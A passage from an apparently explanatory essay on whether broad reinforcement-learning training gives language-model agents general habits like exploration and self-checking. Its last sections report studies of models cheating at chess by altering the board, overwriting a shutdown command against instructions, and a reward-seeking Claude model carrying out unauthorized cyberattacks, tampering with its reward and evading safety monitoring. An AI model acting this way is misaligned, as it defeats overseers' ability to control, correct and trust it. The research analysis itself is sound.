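Later projects have continued in this direction. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a system called AgentScaler builds environments from 30,000 software interfaces taken from existing datasets. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek also turns its employees' complaints about model failures into new environments. The mix of training tasks then depends partly on what the current model gets wrong, as it did under XLand's automatic curriculum.

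### A few kinds of task or many

An experiment by DeepSeek comes close to comparing narrow and broad training. DeepSeek took a version of its model that had not yet gone through its final reinforcement learning and trained it only on the artificial tasks. The model's scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use, one of which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had reinforcement learning only in search and code environments, which did not improve its scores on these tests.

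This result fits the idea that variety produces general skills, but the artificial tasks also resemble the tests more closely than software repair does. The artificial tasks and the tests both involve calling unfamiliar tools to satisfy a list of conditions. The two models differed in other ways too, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* shows the scores only in a plot. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on either 20 or 1,827 artificial environments, with the same number of tasks and the same amount of computation.

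Narrow training seems to have worked better for another developer, the Chinese company Xiaomi. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model at large scale to fix real software bugs. The model reads and edits files, runs commands and earns reward if the program passes its tests. This training also improved its results on other kinds of agent task, on mathematics and on general reasoning. The developers think the model learned problem-solving abilities that transfer broadly. If so, one kind of task was enough to teach those abilities, although software repair is itself fairly varied.

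Scores don't show which behaviors transferred, but DeepSeek mentions one that resembles the useless detour for a key. Its model often checks its own work redundantly, and in some tests it checks for so long that it runs out of room for text and scores worse. Checking helps with almost any task that has a right answer, so training probably reinforced it often. The model has this habit even though training included a penalty for length.

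But a model that is unsure of its answer may have good reason to check again. Researchers could test whether the habit is cached by adding a tool that reliably certifies correct answers, confirming that the model understands what the tool does, and counting how often the model keeps checking after it receives a certificate.

### Nine kinds of game, then a tenth

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether language models can carry exploration over to unfamiliar tasks. It used ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and customer service. In each, the model must find hidden information within a limited number of turns.

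The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, attempt most training tasks 20 times each. For each task, they kept the successful attempt that took the fewest turns and paired it with a clearly worse one picked at random. They first trained the model to imitate about 17,000 good attempts. They then used about 5,300 pairs to make the model's choices in the better attempt more likely relative to those in the worse one. The model learns from recorded attempts, so this isn't strictly reinforcement learning during play. The researchers chose this method to save computing power and expect live training to work better.

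Training on all ten groups raised the model's success rate by an average of 47%, so a rate of 40% would become about 59%. The model also needed fewer turns. The more important runs left one group out of training and tested the model on it. In one run, this group was a bandit task, in which the model has 20 tries to find out which of several options gives the most reward. The model's success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training only on the other nine groups. Only one bandit task is listed for testing, so this figure doesn't show how well the skill carries over to other bandit tasks.

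Performance improved in every left-out group in Tajwar and colleagues' main results, but barely in Mastermind, where the player deduces a secret code from feedback on each guess. This is surprising because the training set included Wordle, which works in much the same way. A general habit of trying guesses may not help much when the hard part is working out what the feedback implies.

These runs are good evidence that training on some exploration tasks improves exploration in others. They don't isolate the effect of breadth, because they compare training on nine groups with training on none, not with training on one or two. The researchers also chose all ten groups because exploring was useful in them, and selecting quick successes directly favored efficient questions.

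Tajwar and colleagues describe the result as "a form of amortized exploration", meaning that the model partly learns how to explore ahead of time. This is close to caching, but the model could be storing a method for choosing good questions rather than the questions themselves. The researchers want the model to gather only the information it needs, and picking the fastest successes discourages curiosity for its own sake.

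### Making early mistakes pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a language model explore less. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares this training with a method that gives the model up to three attempts at the same task, much as AdA had several trials. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

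An action in one attempt gets credit for rewards in later ones. If n is the number of the current attempt and gₘ is the reward from attempt m, the credit is roughly

Gₙ = gₙ + 0.6 × gₙ₊₁ + 0.6² × gₙ₊₂.

Suppose a first attempt fails but reveals something that lets the second attempt succeed and receive a reward of 1. The actions in the first attempt then receive a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary training would give them none. The reflection also receives credit from the attempt that follows it.

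The researchers used the small language model Qwen3-4B and gave both methods the same number of attempts per training update. The success rates of the untrained model and of the model trained with RLOO, one of the ordinary methods, show how much it helped to allow more attempts.

| | Success within one attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, untrained | 6.8% | 12.9% |
| Sokoban, RLOO | 13.5% | 18.8% |
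| Minesweeper, untrained | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Minesweeper, RLOO | 48.8% | 51.6% |
| Online shopping, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Online shopping, RLOO | 67.6% | 69.1% |

Ordinary training made the model far better at Minesweeper, but allowing it two extra attempts raised its success rate by only 2.8 percentage points. If every board were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that wins 48.8% of the time would win at least once in three attempts on about 87% of boards. Boards differ in difficulty, but the small gain suggests that the trained model often repeated the same mistakes.

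Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method raised success rates by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in online shopping. The method kept the games the same but changed whether early exploration was rewarded. The gains agree with the earlier evidence that agents learn to explore when exploring is useful often enough. The Sokoban gain may have a different cause, since the whole board is visible and there is nothing to discover. The model may simply have learned to revise a bad plan.

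In Minesweeper, Jiang and colleagues also measured how varied the model's sequences of moves were. Their method kept more of the untrained model's variety than ordinary training did. So some of the trained agent's exploration existed before it played for reward, and their method partly prevented training from removing it.

### When reflection rarely appeared

Language models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning often begin to check their own steps and go back to correct them, even if nobody has shown them examples. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, looked for the same behavior after training on open-ended requests, from creative writing to casual conversation. A second language model scored the responses, because such requests have no single correct answer.

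Reflective reasoning "rarely appeared" when the training used only these requests. The model tended to do little or no real thinking before answering, and its answers became needlessly long. This observation is preliminary and is based on examples rather than a measured rate.

The result is still some evidence against the view that breadth alone produces general behaviors, since the requests covered many subjects. Rechecking can correct a wrong calculation, but it seldom changes the score of a friendly chat. However, the two kinds of training also differed in the quality of the reward. Zeng and colleagues point out that a learned scoring model is easier to exploit than a rule that compares an answer with the correct one.

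They also suggest that pretraining plays a part. Step-by-step reasoning in text is concentrated in science and mathematics, so this behavior may be easier for a model to reproduce in those subjects.

Their solution was to mix about 36,000 open-ended requests with about 304,000 problems in mathematics and science. They also penalized answers to the open-ended requests that were much longer than the thinking that preceded them. The scoring model gives each answer between −5 and 5 points, and an answer 1,280 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the thinking loses one point. The designers thus directly rewarded something close to the behavior they wanted, as XLand's designers did with self reward-play. If reflection then appears on open-ended requests, it can't be attributed entirely to the variety of subjects.

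### An agent in games it has not trained on

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that, like XLand's agents, moves through three-dimensional worlds. It is built on Gemini, the company's language and image model. It follows written instructions, using the screen image as input and controlling games through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial video games. The training used mostly recordings of human players at first, then reinforcement learning.

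The researchers tested SIMA 2 in two games that they had left out of this training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In both games, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two.

SIMA 2 trained on a similar range of games to SIMA 1, with Space Engineers the only new one. Its better performance in unfamiliar games therefore probably comes more from Gemini than from training on more games, though it also had reinforcement learning and other improvements. Pretraining is especially likely to have helped in Minecraft, because people have written so much about the game. The researchers chose it partly to test how far the agent could rely on what Gemini had learned in pretraining. ASKA has been publicly available only since June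 2024, so Gemini would have learned less about it.

Knowing about games is not enough to play them. Without the additional training, a small version of Gemini succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger version in 7.0%. These low scores mostly reflect how poorly the models controlled the games, so we can't infer from them whether the models would have tried sensible things with better control. The scores also cover only the training environments. Measuring what training added in new games would require running Gemini without the additional training in ASKA and Minecraft too.

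The agent also failed because it explored poorly, while new human players more often failed because they ran out of time. The agent gathered coal, stone and wood as instructed, so this, like the object-gathering task in XLand, is no evidence that it collects resources as a means to other goals.

### Tests for self-preservation and power-seeking

Some researchers test directly for the behaviors that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes two such tests. In one, language models play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally cheat by altering the board, especially when they've been told in the prompt that they can't win by normal play.

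Because of that sentence, the model doesn't have to work out for itself that ordinary play will fail, and its only choices are to lose or to cheat. Thorstad argues that an agent may pass up a step that would help it, so the test should show what the model does unprompted. The natural control is to give it the same opponent without the remark. Winning at chess is also only one goal, so even unprompted cheating would not show that the model takes control of its surroundings whatever its goal.

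In the other test, the model is solving a series of mathematics problems when it receives a request to shut itself down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, occasionally even after explicit instructions not to. The prompt doesn't suggest doing this, but a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks might treat the shutdown as another obstacle to solving the remaining problems. To distinguish this habit from a general tendency to keep running, the experimenters could make the request after the last problem, when the model has nothing left to finish.

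The AI company Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers to look for serious misbehavior. Such simulations can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Anthropic distinguishes harm that a model causes by carrying out a request from harm that it causes in pursuit of its own motives. A model that acquires money because the user asked it to belongs to the first group, so its behavior is not evidence about convergent means.

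*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large Claude model that researchers trained in 80 production environments they knew allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers conclude that it seeks reward within the current episode by almost any means. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the episode.

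The tasks in those 80 environments presumably differed, but the model could earn reward by cheating in all of them. This fits the idea that training reinforces what its tasks have in common. Self-preservation would have been useful in training only if the model could lose reward by being shut down, which may never have come up. We can't tell from the experiment whether 800 such environments would have had a stronger effect than 80, or whether eight would have been enough.

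This model also seems to have learned more than a fixed routine, since it used harmful methods to try to succeed across different simulations. It is therefore more likely to have a learned goal than an agent that picks up useless keys. But that goal appears to be reward, and computer access or freedom from monitoring may only be ways to get more of it.

### Separating training from what human text supplies

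In several of these studies, pretraining supplied some of the behavior that later training strengthened. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a good starting model, because it can only select from attempts the model already makes. If the model never asked an informative question, it would have no successful attempt to imitate. Reinforcement learning during play also depends on the model succeeding occasionally.

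Researchers could separate the sources of a behavior by measuring it in one starting model and in copies trained on few or many environments. Tajwar and colleagues published a before-and-after comparison on unseen games, and DeepSeek's experiment approximates the comparison between few and many environments. Combining the two would give results like these invented ones, which show how often a model makes an unnecessary check.

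| Model | Share of new tasks with an unnecessary check |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% |
| After training on 20 environments | 45% |
| After training on 2,000 environments | 50% |

Comparing all the models would show that 30 of the last model's 50 percentage points were there at the start, 15 came from training on a few environments, and only 5 came from the greater breadth. Someone who tested only the last model might credit broad training with the entire 50%.

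This subtraction works only if the effects of pretraining and later training add together. If the later training instead amplifies what the model learned from text, the same environments could have a large effect on one starting model and none on another. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with a model pretrained on different text. They should also use copies that have not yet been trained to imitate other agents. DeepSeek's starting model is a doubtful baseline because some of its training examples came from specialist models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

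Inventing a useful step that no human has written about would be easier than removing every description of exploration from a model's pretraining text, which would be nearly impossible. Since programs can now generate thousands of environments and tools, researchers could add a tool with a meaningless name that unlocks the database in some tasks. They would vary the number of goals and the share of tasks in which the tool helps, as with the keys in the grid house. In the test, the database would already be open, and the model would be told this. If it still called the tool more often than a copy that had never needed it, the habit would have to come from training on tasks.

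A similar experiment could test for resource gathering. During training, the model would collect an invented item that it can exchange for extra searches. The test would make searches free and unlimited, and would end before the item could become useful again. The item's description should not suggest money, because a model that recognized it as money might hoard it for reasons it had learned from people.
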